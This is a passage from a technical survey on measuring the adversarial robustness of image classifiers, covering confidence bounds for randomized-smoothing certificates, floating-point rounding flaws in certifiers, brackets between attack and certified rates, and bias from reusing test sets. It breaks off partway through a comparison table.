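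3. The noise is independent from image to image, so Bernstein's inequality limits how far this number can exceed its mean. With probability at least 1 − ρ, it is at most αB + √(2Bα(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)) + ln(1/ρ)/3.
4. The number of good images is at least Y minus this limit. Replacing B with m minus the number of good images in the first term, and with m under the square root, leaves an inequality that can be solved for the number of good images. Dividing by m gives the theorem.

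If 245 of 500 images (49%) are reported as correct and robust, and α = ρ = 0.001, the three subtracted terms are 0.10, 0.53 and 0.46 percentage points, and the bound is 47.96%. With 99.9% confidence, the smoothed classifier is correct and robust on at least 240 of the 500 images. Bernstein's inequality is loose for such small counts, and an exact binomial calculation raises the minimum from 240 to 242. When Cohen and colleagues plotted the bound against the uncorrected figure for 500 ImageNet images, the two curves almost coincided.

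The theorem covers one radius at a time, but counting false certificates gives a bound for the whole curve. Over 500 images, the certifier issues at most 0.5 false certificates on average, and the probability that it issues more than four is about 0.02%. Four false certificates would inflate the curve by at most 0.8 percentage points at any radius.

The noise is the only source of randomness in Theorem 6, so the bound concerns those 500 images and no others.

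### A bound for the population

Let q be the probability that the certifier, given a random labelled input and fresh noise, reports the correct label and a radius above r. Let p be the probability that the smoothed classifier really is correct and robust at r on a random input. The certifier reports a robust input with probability at most 1 and any other input with probability at most α, so

q ≤ p + α(1 − p), and therefore p ≥ (q − α)/(1 − α).

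The same inequality is simpler in terms of risk. The adversarial risk of the smoothed classifier is 1 − p and its certified risk is 1 − q, and rearranging gives

adversarial risk ≤ certified risk / (1 − α).

If a certifier is always sound, the adversarial risk cannot exceed the certified risk. With α = 0.1%, the adversarial risk can be at most 1.001 times the certified risk.

The number of reported images is binomial with success probability q, so 245 out of 500 gives the same one-sided 95% lower limit on q as in the previous section, 45.2%. The formula lowers this by about 0.05 points, and the bound on p still rounds to 45.2%. The bound needs no second failure probability, because q already averages over the noise.

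The choice of images therefore lowers the bound by 3.8 points, and the noise lowers it by 0.05. At the 99.9% confidence used for Theorem 6, the bound on p would be about 42%, compared with 48% for the 500 tested images alone. Testing more images reduces the error from image sampling but not the error from noise, which only a smaller α reduces. The two errors would be equal at about 2.6 million images, so image sampling is the larger source of error for any realistic test set.

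### All certificates true at once

A few false certificates hardly change certified test accuracy, but they matter to someone who vouches for every image on a published list of certified images. With α = 0.1%, the probability that 500 runs produce no false certificate is only guaranteed to be at least 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, up to ten certificates could be false on average.

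The probability that at least one certificate is false is at most the sum of the individual probabilities. For 99.9% confidence that all 500 are true, the evaluator can therefore set α to 0.001/500, or 0.0002%. At noise level 0.25, this smaller α lowers the largest radius that 100,000 noisy copies can certify from 0.95 to 0.91, and radii well below the maximum shrink far less. An evaluator who has kept the vote counts can recompute the radii at the new α without running the network again.

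### Rounding errors

The proofs behind certificates use real numbers, but computers store a limited number of digits and round after almost every operation. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, showed that an attacker can exploit this rounding. Their method moves the input by the full certified radius in the direction in which the label changes soonest, then tries thousands of neighbouring points that differ only in the last digits. In one MNIST example, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925, and a perturbation with a computed size of 333.6087764918924 changed the label.

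Computing the size of a perturbation also involves rounding, so for linear models the test was repeated with a guaranteed upper bound on the size.

| Model and certifier | Size of perturbation | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers, exact formula | Ordinary arithmetic | about 50% |
| Random linear classifiers, exact formula | Guaranteed upper bound | about 5% |
| Linear classifiers on MNIST, exact formula | Ordinary arithmetic | up to 23.2% |
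| Linear classifiers on MNIST, exact formula | Guaranteed upper bound | up to 0.16% |
| Very small network on MNIST, β-CROWN | Ordinary arithmetic | 53 of 2,078 (2.6%) |
| Small network on MNIST, mixed-integer solver | Ordinary arithmetic | 1,531 of 9,671 (15.8%) |

These percentages do not measure how much rounding inflates certified accuracy. For the neural networks, Jin and colleagues found a perturbation that changed the label, then ran the certifier at exactly that distance. Evaluators normally fix the radius in advance, so rounding matters only for images whose nearest label change lies almost exactly at that radius. Such images should be rare unless someone has designed the network to exploit rounding.

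Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius does not reliably fix the problem. Jin and colleagues built a linear model with extreme values whose computed radius was off by up to about 1,000. They recommend interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, and always rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up. This reduced the success rate of their attack on random linear classifiers to zero.

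A correct bound on a network's exact output may still be wrong for the output that a particular machine computes, which depends on the precision and order of its operations. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) constructed networks that detect such features and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verifier the researchers tested. Networks with a small Lipschitz constant should be less exposed to this problem, because they do not amplify small errors much from layer to layer. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) studies such networks.

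Rounding can undermine randomized smoothing more thoroughly. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, used a one-line classifier that subtracts 210/255 from a number, adds it back, and returns 1 if the result equals the original number. Noisy copies of 210/255 pass this test practically every time, because rounding leaves a trace of the starting value in them, while noisy copies of 0 pass only 46% of the time. The certifier reports a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, although the smoothed classifier gives a different label at 0, which is 0.82 away. The smoothing theorem requires noisy copies of neighbouring inputs to overlap heavily, but in floating-point arithmetic they may hardly overlap.

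Voráček and Hein extended the trick to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, which they sorted into two groups of five classes. Their classifier had 100% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 3, yet every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1, so the true share at radius 3 was zero. The formula (q − α)/(1 − α) fails because the certifier issues false certificates far more often than α allows. Extra noisy copies would only make the false radii larger. Voráček and Hein warn that a company could combine such a classifier with a normal network to fake certificates on a known test set.

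They also devised a sound version of smoothing that adds almost no computation for images. On the ordinary classifiers they tried, its certificates were very similar to the standard ones. Rounding has therefore probably not noticeably inflated smoothing results reported in good faith, but an evaluator who does not trust the developer should insist on the sound version. Jin and colleagues also reported attacks on smoothing that succeeded on up to 21% of certified images with 100 noisy copies and 4.8% with 10,000. They did not separate rounding from sampling error, but the drop suggests that sampling error accounts for much of the attacks' success.

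### Predicting the radius instead of sampling

Certifying an image with thousands of noisy copies is too slow for many uses. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict the result of the vote from a single run on the unaltered image. The surrogate's training targets come from running the original network on up to 10,000 noisy copies of each training image.

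The surrogate can overestimate the vote, and conformal calibration corrects for this. On a separate set of images, the method compares the surrogate's top probability with a lower confidence limit computed from real noisy copies. It then sets an offset δ large enough to cover the overestimate on all but a share γ of these images. For a new image with top probability s, the reported radius is σΦ⁻¹(s − δ), provided that s − δ exceeds one half.

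The guarantee applies to a random new image from the same distribution as the calibration images. With probability at least 1 − β − γ, where β is the error level of the confidence limits, s − δ is at most the true share of the image's noisy copies that get the surrogate's label. If this holds and s − δ exceeds one half, the smoothed classifier gives the image the same label as the surrogate and keeps that label throughout the reported radius.

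This guarantee is weaker than that of ordinary smoothing, in which α limits the error on every image separately. The surrogate always returns the same radius for the same image, so repeating the calculation cannot correct a false certificate. Every image of some difficult kind could have a false certificate, provided such images are rare enough in the population.

The main experiments also set β + γ to 25%. The probability of a false certificate is then at most 25%, so the true share p is at least q − 0.25. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, Park and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 27.4% at radius zero, which would guarantee a true share of only 2.4% even without sampling error. Stricter calibration is possible but reduces the certified radius. At a 1% failure level on CIFAR-10, the average offset is 0.40, which limits the radius to about 0.06 even when the surrogate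 is completely confident.

Some of the reported certified accuracies also conflict with the paper's own offsets. At the 1% level on CIFAR-100, a data set with 100 classes, the offset is 0.76, so s − δ can never exceed one half and certified accuracy should be zero. The paper lists 33.91%, the same as at every other level. In its main comparison, an earlier surrogate method has an offset of 0.98 on CIFAR-100, so its certified accuracy should also be zero, but the paper lists 17.76%. These figures look like ordinary accuracy, so the finding that RRISE comes within 0.84 points of sampled smoothing is little evidence about certification.

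The most serious limitation arises under attack, because the certificate covers the smoothed classifier but the deployed system returns the surrogate's label. Their labels agree on the original image if the certificate is valid, but an attacker submits an altered image, which the surrogate may label differently even within the certified radius. Computing a new certificate for the altered image doesn't help, because the attacker chose that image and the calibration covers only random ones.

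Ordinary smoothing must also estimate the vote when it makes a prediction, but its error limit applies to altered images too. The prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues returns a label other than the smoothed classifier's with probability at most α on any input, though an attacker may be able to make it abstain by bringing the vote close to a tie. A system using RRISE could run the same procedure on every image it receives, but each prediction would then need noisy copies again.

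## Bracketing adversarial risk between attacks and certificates

On any set of inputs, the adversarial rate lies between the attack rate and the certified rate, so an evaluator can bound it on both sides by running an attack and a certifier on those inputs.

Suppose an evaluator tests 10,000 inputs. The classifier mislabels 3,500 of them, either unaltered or after an attack. The certifier proves that the classifications of 6,000 others are correct and robust, and the remaining 500 are undecided. The adversarial risk on these inputs is therefore between 35% and 40%.

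### From the test inputs to the population

The bracket is certain for these 10,000 inputs, however they were chosen, except for false certificates that sampling noise and rounding can cause. Each of the 3,500 broken inputs has a mislabelled point in its perturbation set, which anyone can check by running the classifier on it. Each of the 6,000 certified inputs has a proof of robustness. The 500 undecided inputs could all be robust or all be breakable, so the true number of breakable inputs is between 3,500 and 4,000.

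Both ends are estimates of population values. The sample may contain unusually many breakable inputs, in which case the attack risk is below 35%, or unusually many easy ones, in which case the certified risk is above 40%. The evaluator therefore needs a lower confidence limit for the attack risk and an upper one for the certified risk. With an error probability of 2.5% each, the Clopper-Pearson limits are 34.1% and 41.0%. The chance that at least one of them is wrong is at most 5%, so the evaluator can have 95% confidence that the adversarial risk is between them.

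Of the 6.9 points between these limits, 1.9 come from sampling and 5 from the undecided inputs. With the same shares, the limits would be about 31% and 44% for a sample of 500 inputs, and 34.9% and 40.1% for a million. Collecting more inputs would remove the rest of the sampling margin but not the 5 points from the undecided inputs.

The limits remain valid even if the evaluator puts extra work into difficult inputs, for example by designing a special attack for a few undecided images. Let B be the number of test inputs that an allowed perturbation can break. If the classifier was fixed in advance, B is binomial with success probability equal to the adversarial risk. Attacks break at most B inputs, so the lower limit computed from the number of broken inputs is no higher than the one B would give. At least B inputs remain uncertified, so the upper limit computed from the number of uncertified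 inputs is no lower than the one B would give. The evaluator can therefore try any number of attacks and certifiers on the same inputs, provided that nobody changes the classifier in response.

### Partial identification

Econometricians call a quantity partially identified if even unlimited data would only confine it to a range. The economist Charles Manski developed much of the theory, and survey non-response is a standard example. If 35% of the people in a survey answer yes, 60% answer no and 5% don't respond, the share who would say yes is between 35% and 40%, however many people the survey reaches. Undecided inputs have the same effect as the missing answers, but the network's weights already determine whether an undecided input is robust, so more computation on the same inputs can narrow the range.

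Both the attack and the certifier failed on the undecided inputs, so there is little reason to expect these inputs to be breakable as often as the rest. Assuming that they are would give 3,500 out of 9,500, or 36.8%. Survey researchers often make the equivalent assumption that people who don't respond resemble those who do.

In *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (2004), Guido Imbens and Manski distinguished an interval that covers the true value from one that covers the whole range of possible values. The limits of 34.1% and 41.0% are for the whole range, so in 95% of repeated samples both the attack risk and the certified risk lie between the limits. Covering only the adversarial risk is easier because it can't be close to both ends of that range at once. If it equals the attack risk, only the lower limit is likely to exclude it, since the upper limit is more than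 ten standard deviations away. The evaluator can therefore allow an error of 5% at each end instead of 2.5%, which narrows the interval to 34.2% to 40.8%. This interval still contains the adversarial risk in 95% of samples, but it contains the whole range in only about 90%.

This shortcut fails when few inputs are undecided. If the two ends coincide, an error at either end excludes the true value, and allowing 5% at each would give only 90% confidence. Imbens and Manski's method chooses the multiplier z from

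Φ(z + Δ/s) − Φ(−z) = 0.95,

where Δ is the width of the range, s is the larger of the two standard deviations and Φ is the normal distribution function. The limits are then z standard deviations outside the measured ends. For Δ = 0, z is the usual 1.96, and for a wide range it is 1.645. The change happens quickly. With only 50 undecided inputs out of 10,000, z is already about 1.68.

In the example, the total width shrinks by only 0.3 points. A safety argument usually needs only the upper limit, whose one-sided 95% value is 40.8% under either approach.

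### What narrows each end

Stronger attacks can raise the lower end of the bracket. Longer time limits and tighter relaxations, which enclose the neurons' kinks, can lower the upper end. Complete search can move both ends. The evaluator needs to run these methods only on undecided inputs, since no sound method can reverse a valid result for the others.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, measured how much each method contributes. Most fast certifiers at the time enclosed each neuron's kink in a convex region, such as a triangle, and differed in how tightly they did so. Salman and colleagues computed the best result any certifier of this type could achieve, which required solving a separate optimisation problem for every neuron. The experiments used more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000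 machines.

They compared this best relaxation with a fast one, with projected gradient descent, and with an exact solver limited to one hour per problem. The exact solver assigns a variable equal to 0 or 1 to each neuron that could be on either side of its kink, then searches the combinations. The table shows the results on the MNIST test set for small networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The radii are in the ℓ∞ norm, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

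| Training | Radius | Broken by gradient attack | Broken by attack or solver | Not certified by solver | Not certified by best relaxation | Not certified by fast relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16% | 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 53.37% | 53.37% | 94.04% | 97.95% | 99.39% |
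| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On the relaxation | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| On the relaxation | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

Adversarial training means training on attacked images. Training on the relaxation means minimising the certifier's upper bound on the loss. For networks trained on the relaxation, the solver finished within its time limit at radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the lower bound from attacks equalled the upper bound from certificates. At radius 0.1, the adversarial rate on the test set is exactly 14.45%.

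For the ordinary network at radius 0.05, the ends of the bracket stayed more than 40 points apart even with the exact solver. Sampling error is at most about one point at each end if the percentages cover all 10,000 test images. At radius 0.02, the same network's gap was only 3.3 points. A larger perturbation set leaves more neurons that could be on either side of their kinks, so the solver has more combinations to search.

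The best relaxation improved on the fast one but did not close the gap. For the adversarially trained network, it lowered the upper end by about 10 points, and the exact solver lowered it by another 27. Salman and colleagues call this limit a barrier. A certifier that encloses each neuron separately does not account for how the neurons in a layer vary together, and the resulting errors accumulate from layer to layer. Their suggestions for getting around the barrier included combining relaxations with branch-and-bound search, as the strongest certifiers now do.

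The exact results also show what share of undecided inputs, those on which both the gradient attack and the certifier failed, are breakable. With the fast relaxation as the certifier, the share ranged from 22% to 32% across the four radii at which the solver finished. With the best relaxation, it ranged from 28% to 89%. A better certifier removes robust inputs from the undecided group and leaves the breakable ones, so no fixed share can serve as a correction.

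Two networks can sometimes be compared without exact results. At radius 0.1, the network trained on the relaxation has a certified rate of 14.45%, and the adversarially trained network in the table has an attack rate of 16.25%. The first network is therefore more robust on these images. With 10,000 images, the gap of 1.8 points also exceeds the sum of the two sampling margins, about 1.4 points. A second adversarially trained network, with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, has an attack rate of 14.36%. This is slightly below the first network's certified rate, so the two rates don't show which of these networks is more robust.

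### Brackets for networks from 2026

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports both ends for networks trained with CC-Dist. The loss in this method mixes the network's scores under attack with guaranteed bounds on those scores. The network also learns to reproduce the internal features of an adversarially trained teacher network. De Palma used AutoAttack for the lower end and branch-and-bound, with up to 600 seconds per image, for the upper end. Each figure is the average of six training runs, and the radii are again in the ℓ∞ norm.

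| Data set | Radius | Attack rate | Certified rate | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 29.38% | 35.57% | 6.19 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 63.60% | 64.95% | 1.35 points |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 67.70% | 72.39% | 4.69 points |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | 1/255 | 81.65% | 85.88% | 4.23 points |

De Palma's error bars for CIFAR-10 are at most half a point, but they cover only the variation between training runs, not the choice of test images. With 10,000 test images, sampling error widens the bracket by about 0.9 points at each end. At radius 2/255, the population bracket is 28.5% to 36.5%. Most of its width comes from undecided images, so more computation would narrow it more than new data would. At radius 8/255, the population bracket is 62.7% to 65.9%, and more than half of its width comes from sampling. Although this bracket is narrow, the network misclassifies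 or fails under attack on almost two thirds of the images.

CC-IBP, the method De Palma started from, has a bracket of 30.97% to 36.49% at radius 2/255. CC-Dist lowers both ends, and at each end De Palma's confidence intervals for the two methods across training runs don't overlap. This is strong evidence that CC-Dist networks resist AutoAttack better and are easier to certify. It does not prove that their adversarial risk is lower, because the two brackets overlap from about 31% to 35.6%.

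A comparison with the teacher is even less certain. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the teacher's attack rate under AutoAttack is 26.74%, compared with 29.29% for the first of the six CC-Dist networks. But the certifier verified the teacher on only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. With the sampling margins, the teacher's adversarial risk could be anywhere from 25.9% to 99.6%.

The same problem affects broader claims about training methods. In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) found that certified training usually led to higher error under attack than adversarial training, by up to 15 points on CIFAR-10. They measured this error with AutoAttack and warn that such lower bounds may substantially underestimate the true error. Their conclusion is probably right for most of the networks they tested, but it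 depends on AutoAttack underestimating the error by a similarly small amount for both kinds of network.

### Attack rates that later rose

An attack's success rate can be far below the true adversarial risk, as tests of published defences have shown. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) publicly ranks defences using AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to break. By 2021 it had more than 120 evaluations. For almost all of the defences, AutoAttack broke more images than the original papers had reported, and for several the reported robustness was much too high.

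In the most extreme case they describe, the developers of a CIFAR-10 defence had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack, which is an attack rate of 47.6%. AutoAttack raised the rate to 81.5%. Croce and colleagues then noticed that Square Attack, the only component that uses no gradients, had broken far more images than the gradient-based components. This suggested that the defence was hiding its gradients without being robust. They reran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, and the rate rose to 92.6%.

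The original 47.6% was a valid lower bound on the adversarial rate, but treating it as an estimate was a mistake. On 10,000 images, the sampling margin would have been about one percentage point, while the attack had missed at least 45 percentage points. A confidence interval around an attack rate therefore does not measure how much the attack may have missed.

Croce and colleagues responded by adding a warning to AutoAttack for when Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks. They also excluded three kinds of classifier that tend to defeat standard attacks without being robust: those with zero gradients, those that use randomness, and those that solve an optimisation problem for each prediction. Excluding classifiers that use randomness rules out randomized smoothing.

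The ranking covers only the attack end of the bracket. Croce and colleagues argue that certificates often severely underestimate robustness, especially for networks not trained for certification, and that attacks usually give a closer estimate. De Palma's teacher, with 1.2% certified accuracy, is a recent example of a network not trained for certification. Attack rates also seem to have settled for the well-studied networks. On one standard CIFAR-10 defence, the best and second-best attacks in the ranking differed by only 0.03 points. This agreement is reassuring, but different attacks can share a weakness, and only a certificate can rule out adversarial examples that they all miss.

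### A population guarantee against one attack

In *PROSAC*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024) propose a statistical test of whether a model is safe under attack. The user names an attack, such as projected gradient descent with a given norm and radius, and lists the settings the attacker might choose, such as the number and size of the steps. The user also sets a risk threshold and an error level, which are 10% and 5% in the experiments. The null hypothesis is that the population risk exceeds 10% for at least one listed setting. The user declares the model safe if the test rejects this hypothesis, which happens with probability at most 5% when the model is unsafe.

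For each setting λ, the method attacks n images and computes the share r on which the attack succeeds. With t as the threshold, the p-value for that setting is

p(λ) = min{ exp(−n·h(r, t)), e · P(Bin(n, t) ≤ nr) },

where h(r, t) = r ln(r/t) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − t)) and Bin(n, t) is a binomial count. (The formula as printed needs one correction. If r is above t, it should be replaced with t in the first term, since otherwise a very high attack rate would also give a small p-value.) The p-value for the model is the maximum of p(λ) over all the settings.

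Taking the maximum p-value requires no correction for the number of settings. Suppose the model is unsafe because one setting has a risk above 10%. The model passes the test only if every p-value is at most 5%, including the one for that setting. That p-value is at most 5% with probability at most 5%, so adding more settings can only make the unsafe model less likely to pass.

Feng and colleagues tested nine ImageNet classifiers on 1,000 images. Six had ordinary training (three sizes of ResNet, a convolutional design, and three sizes of vision transformer), and three had adversarial training. With 1,000 images, a model counts as safe under the test if no setting succeeds on more than 80 of them. An ordinary binomial test would permit 84 successes, but the formula here includes a factor of e to allow for scores other than success or failure. Larger models had lower p-values than smaller ones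 of the same design, transformers had lower p-values than ResNets, and adversarial training generally helped. Because n and t are the same for every model, ranking models by p-value gives the same order as ranking them by their worst observed attack rate. The ranking does not show whether the differences between models are significant.

Attacking 1,000 images under every possible setting is slow, so the method uses Bayesian optimisation to look for the settings with the highest p-values. The algorithm returns the average p-value over its search. Apart from random noise, this average cannot exceed the maximum, so the theory requires a threshold below 5% to keep the 5% guarantee, but the paper does not specify some constants in the formula for this threshold. In a check on one ResNet with 100 settings, though, the search ended with a higher p-value than a full grid, which errs on the safe side.

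The test also defines risk more narrowly than attack risk, because it counts only images that the model classifies correctly before the attack. A model that mislabels every unaltered image would therefore always pass. A model that mislabels 20% of unaltered images and fails under attack on another 8% could pass at the 10% threshold, although its attack risk is 28%.

The main limitation would remain even if the test counted ordinary errors. The test puts an upper limit on the risk from one attack, but that risk is only a lower limit on adversarial risk. In the example with 10,000 inputs, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the attack risk is below 36%, but the adversarial risk may still be 40%. For the defence with a reported attack rate of 47.6%, an evaluator using this kind of test on 10,000 images would have concluded that the risk was below 49%, although later attacks broke 92.6%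 of the images. A larger sample would have increased confidence in that conclusion without making it more accurate about adversarial risk.

Feng and colleagues recommend their method to companies that must demonstrate robustness under laws such as the EU's AI Act. It would suit a company whose attackers can only use a known tool with known settings, but real attackers can use other methods. To bound the risk from every attack within the radius, the company could run the same binomial test on the number of inputs that are misclassified or uncertified. A confidence limit on the certified risk also extends earlier certification methods to the population, although Feng and colleagues describe those methods as limited to the tested inputs.

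### A ceiling from Bayes error

Attacks and certificates both apply to a particular classifier. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) instead estimates the highest certified accuracy that any classifier could reach on a given population. For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, this is 67.49%. If the estimate is correct, every classifier has an adversarial risk of at least 32.5% at this radius. De Palma's bracket of 29.4% to 35.6% would then narrow to 32.5% to 35.6%, half its original width, without any further attack.

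The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve. It is above zero if some inputs could belong to more than one class, such as a blurred photograph that might show a cat or a dog. Requiring robustness makes the problem harder. If we move a random labelled input to a random point in its perturbation set and keep the label, a classifier that is correct and robust at the original input also labels the moved point correctly. A classifier's robust accuracy therefore can't exceed its ordinary accuracy on moved points, which can't exceed one minus their Bayes error. Moving the points blurs the classes into each other, and Zhang and Sun prove that this never reduces the Bayes error.

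Their ceiling adds a second loss. They label every location with its most likely class after blurring, and count all blurred inputs near a boundary between these labels as failures. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) describes the same construction as the sum of the blurred distribution's Bayes error and a boundary term. On Moons, an artificial data set with a known distribution, the Bayes error is 8.54% before blurring and 9.24% after it. The boundary term lowers the ceiling from 90.76% to 85.72%. A network with certified training reached 84.24%.

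The boundary term can overcount because it applies the perturbation twice, first to blur the inputs and again to test whether a blurred input is near a boundary. Suppose inputs are single numbers, with one class spread evenly from 0 to 1 and an equally common class spread evenly from 1.21 to 2.21. At a radius of 0.1, a classifier that switches labels at 1.105 is correct and robust on every input, so the true ceiling is 100%. Zhang and Sun's full formula gives 98.0%, so it is not a guaranteed ceiling, although the first part of their argument is sound.

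The distribution of real images is also unknown. Zhang and Sun estimate it with kernel density estimation, which replaces each image in the data with a small cloud of probability and adds up the clouds. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and even tens of thousands of images cover a space with that many dimensions very thinly, so the estimated overlap between classes depends heavily on the size of the clouds. If images of different classes are always more than twice the radius apart, a perfectly robust classifier exists, though training may never find it.

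Zhang and Sun acknowledge that other researchers consider real data sets well separated. They reply that photographs lose information, and that human annotators disagreed about more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images in one relabelling study. This is good evidence that the Bayes error isn't zero. But they estimate the ordinary Bayes error at only 3.1% to 5.2% for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, so most of the 32.5% must come from the blurring and the boundary term, which depend on the estimated density.

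The paper compares its ceiling with a best certified accuracy of 62.84%, from 2023. De Palma's 64.43% is higher but still below the ceiling. However, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) had already exceeded the ceiling by 0.7 points in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. They used randomized smoothing to certify 68.2% of the CIFAR-10 test set at an ℓ2 radius of 0.435, which is large enough to contain every ℓ∞ perturbation of size 2/255. This does not refute the ceiling, because the sampling margin is 0.9 points and the 68.2% comes from the best of many models tested on the same images.

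AutoAttack results also suggest that the ceiling is too low. De Palma's teacher kept 73.26% accuracy under attack at radius 2/255. If the ceiling is right, AutoAttack must have missed harmful perturbations for nearly 6% of the test images, or somewhat fewer if the test sample happened to be easier than average. That is possible, but 6% would be a large share for a network with standard adversarial training, since different attacks on such networks tend to give similar results. It seems more likely that the overlap between the classes was overestimated. A complete certifier could settle this by deciding enough of the teacher's images, but it proved only six of the first 500 robust.

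## How reusing a test set biases the estimate

The confidence intervals above apply to a classifier that developers chose before scoring it on the test set. Developers often train many networks, score them all on the same test images and report the best. The reported network's certificates are still valid, and its certified accuracy is correct for those images. But that accuracy is, on average, too high as an estimate for new images, because the network with the highest score is likely to be one that happens to suit the test sample.

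### The best of many equal models

Suppose that k networks each have an expected VRA of 60% and succeed or fail independently. A developer scores them on 10,000 images and reports the highest score with its ordinary 95% interval. Each score has a standard deviation of 0.49 percentage points, and the normal approximation gives the following results.

| Networks scored | Average score of the best | How often its interval contains 60% |
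|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 95% |
| 10 | 60.8% | 78% |
| 100 | 61.2% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% | practically never |

The interval around the best score excludes 60% if any of the 100 networks scores more than 1.96 standard deviations above 60%. Each network has a 2.5% chance of scoring that high, so the chance that none does is 0.975¹⁰⁰, or 8%. With only 500 images, the best of the 100 scores would average 65.5%.

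The winning network's certified test accuracy tends to overstate its certified accuracy on new inputs. The choice of network does no harm here, since all the networks are equally good. The bias is smaller if one network is much better than the rest, because it would then score highest on almost any test sample.

### A correction for a list fixed in advance

For one model, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of an error larger than t to 2exp(−2nt²). The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, a rule known as the union bound. If the developers fix a list of k models before anyone looks at the test set, the probability that at least one score is off by more than t is therefore at most

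2k · exp(−2nt²).

Setting this bound to 5% gives a margin of t = √(ln(40k)/(2n)). With 10,000 test inputs, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.0 for 100 and 2.5 for 10,000. It grows slowly with the number of models, k, because k appears only inside a logarithm.

All k margins hold at once with 95% confidence, so they cover whichever model the developers pick, for whatever reason. The models need not be independent. Clopper-Pearson limits with an error probability of 5%/k per model give a tighter interval. If the best score among 100 models is 61.2%, the limits are 59.5% and 62.9%, a range that includes the true 60%.

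The same correction works for whole curves of certified accuracy, because the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz band has the same error formula. Suppose researchers compare three noise levels on 500 ImageNet images and report the best one at each radius, as Cohen and colleagues did in their headline table. A margin of 6.9 percentage points then covers every entry, compared with 6.1 for a single classifier.

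The number k has to include every model whose score could have led someone to report it. If a team trains 300 networks and publishes one, k is 300.

### When scores guide the next model

Developers usually look at a score, change the design and test again, rather than work from a fixed list of models. This adaptive reuse makes the correction invalid even if k counts every model, because the later models depend on the test inputs.

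*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives an attack that shows how badly reusing a test set can bias the estimate. On a task with two labels and 10,000 test inputs, the attacker submits 1,000 lists of random labels and keeps those that score above 50%, about half of them. The attacker then takes a majority vote of the remaining lists on each input. Each of these lists agrees with the true labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The final list scores about 57% on average, although the method would get 50% on new inputs. The corrected margin for a fixed list of 1,001 models would be only 2.3 points, and the attack exceeds it even though only the last submission depended on earlier scores.

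A valid correction has to cover every model that the developers might have tried if the scores had been different. A score on n inputs can take n + 1 values, so a developer who follows a fixed rule could reach up to (n + 1)ᵏ⁻¹ different models in k rounds (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019, *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*). With that many models, the union bound gives a margin of roughly √(k ln(n)/(2n)). The number of models tried, k, is no longer inside a logarithm, and for 100 models and 10,000 inputs the margin is 21 points instead of 2.0.

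*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) founded the study of this problem. The paper compares the sample sizes needed to estimate m averages to a given accuracy. The required size is proportional to log m if the analyst chooses all the averages in advance. If the analyst chooses each average after seeing the exact sample values of earlier ones, the required size is proportional to m in the worst case.

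Dwork and colleagues' remedy is to add random noise to every answer. The noise provides differential privacy, which means that replacing one data point hardly changes the probability of any answer. They proved that an analyst who sees only these noisy answers is unlikely to find a question on which the sample is misleading. With a simple version of this method, the sample size required for m questions grows like √m, apart from logarithmic factors.

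These results assume that the evaluator keeps the test data hidden and releases only scores. But anyone can download the CIFAR-10 test images with their labels, so a developer can see which images a network fails on. This gives the developer far more information than a score. In the extreme case, the developer could store the test labels in the classifier, and no correction based on the number of models would help.

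### Releasing only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt proposed the Ladder, which limits how often the evaluator reveals anything new. The evaluator fixes a step size η and records the best error rate so far. If a new model's error rate is lower than that record by more than η, the evaluator publishes the new rate, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise the evaluator repeats the old record, so the developer learns only that the model was not a clear improvement.

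The record can fall by η at most about 1/η times, so most submissions produce no new information, and the union bound has far fewer possible histories to cover. The table compares the 95% margins that the theory guarantees for 10,000 inputs. The Ladder column uses Blum and Hardt's theorem with the step size that gives the smallest margin, and it applies only to the published record.

| Models scored | Fixed list | Adaptive, all scores released | Adaptive, Ladder |
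|---|---|---|---|
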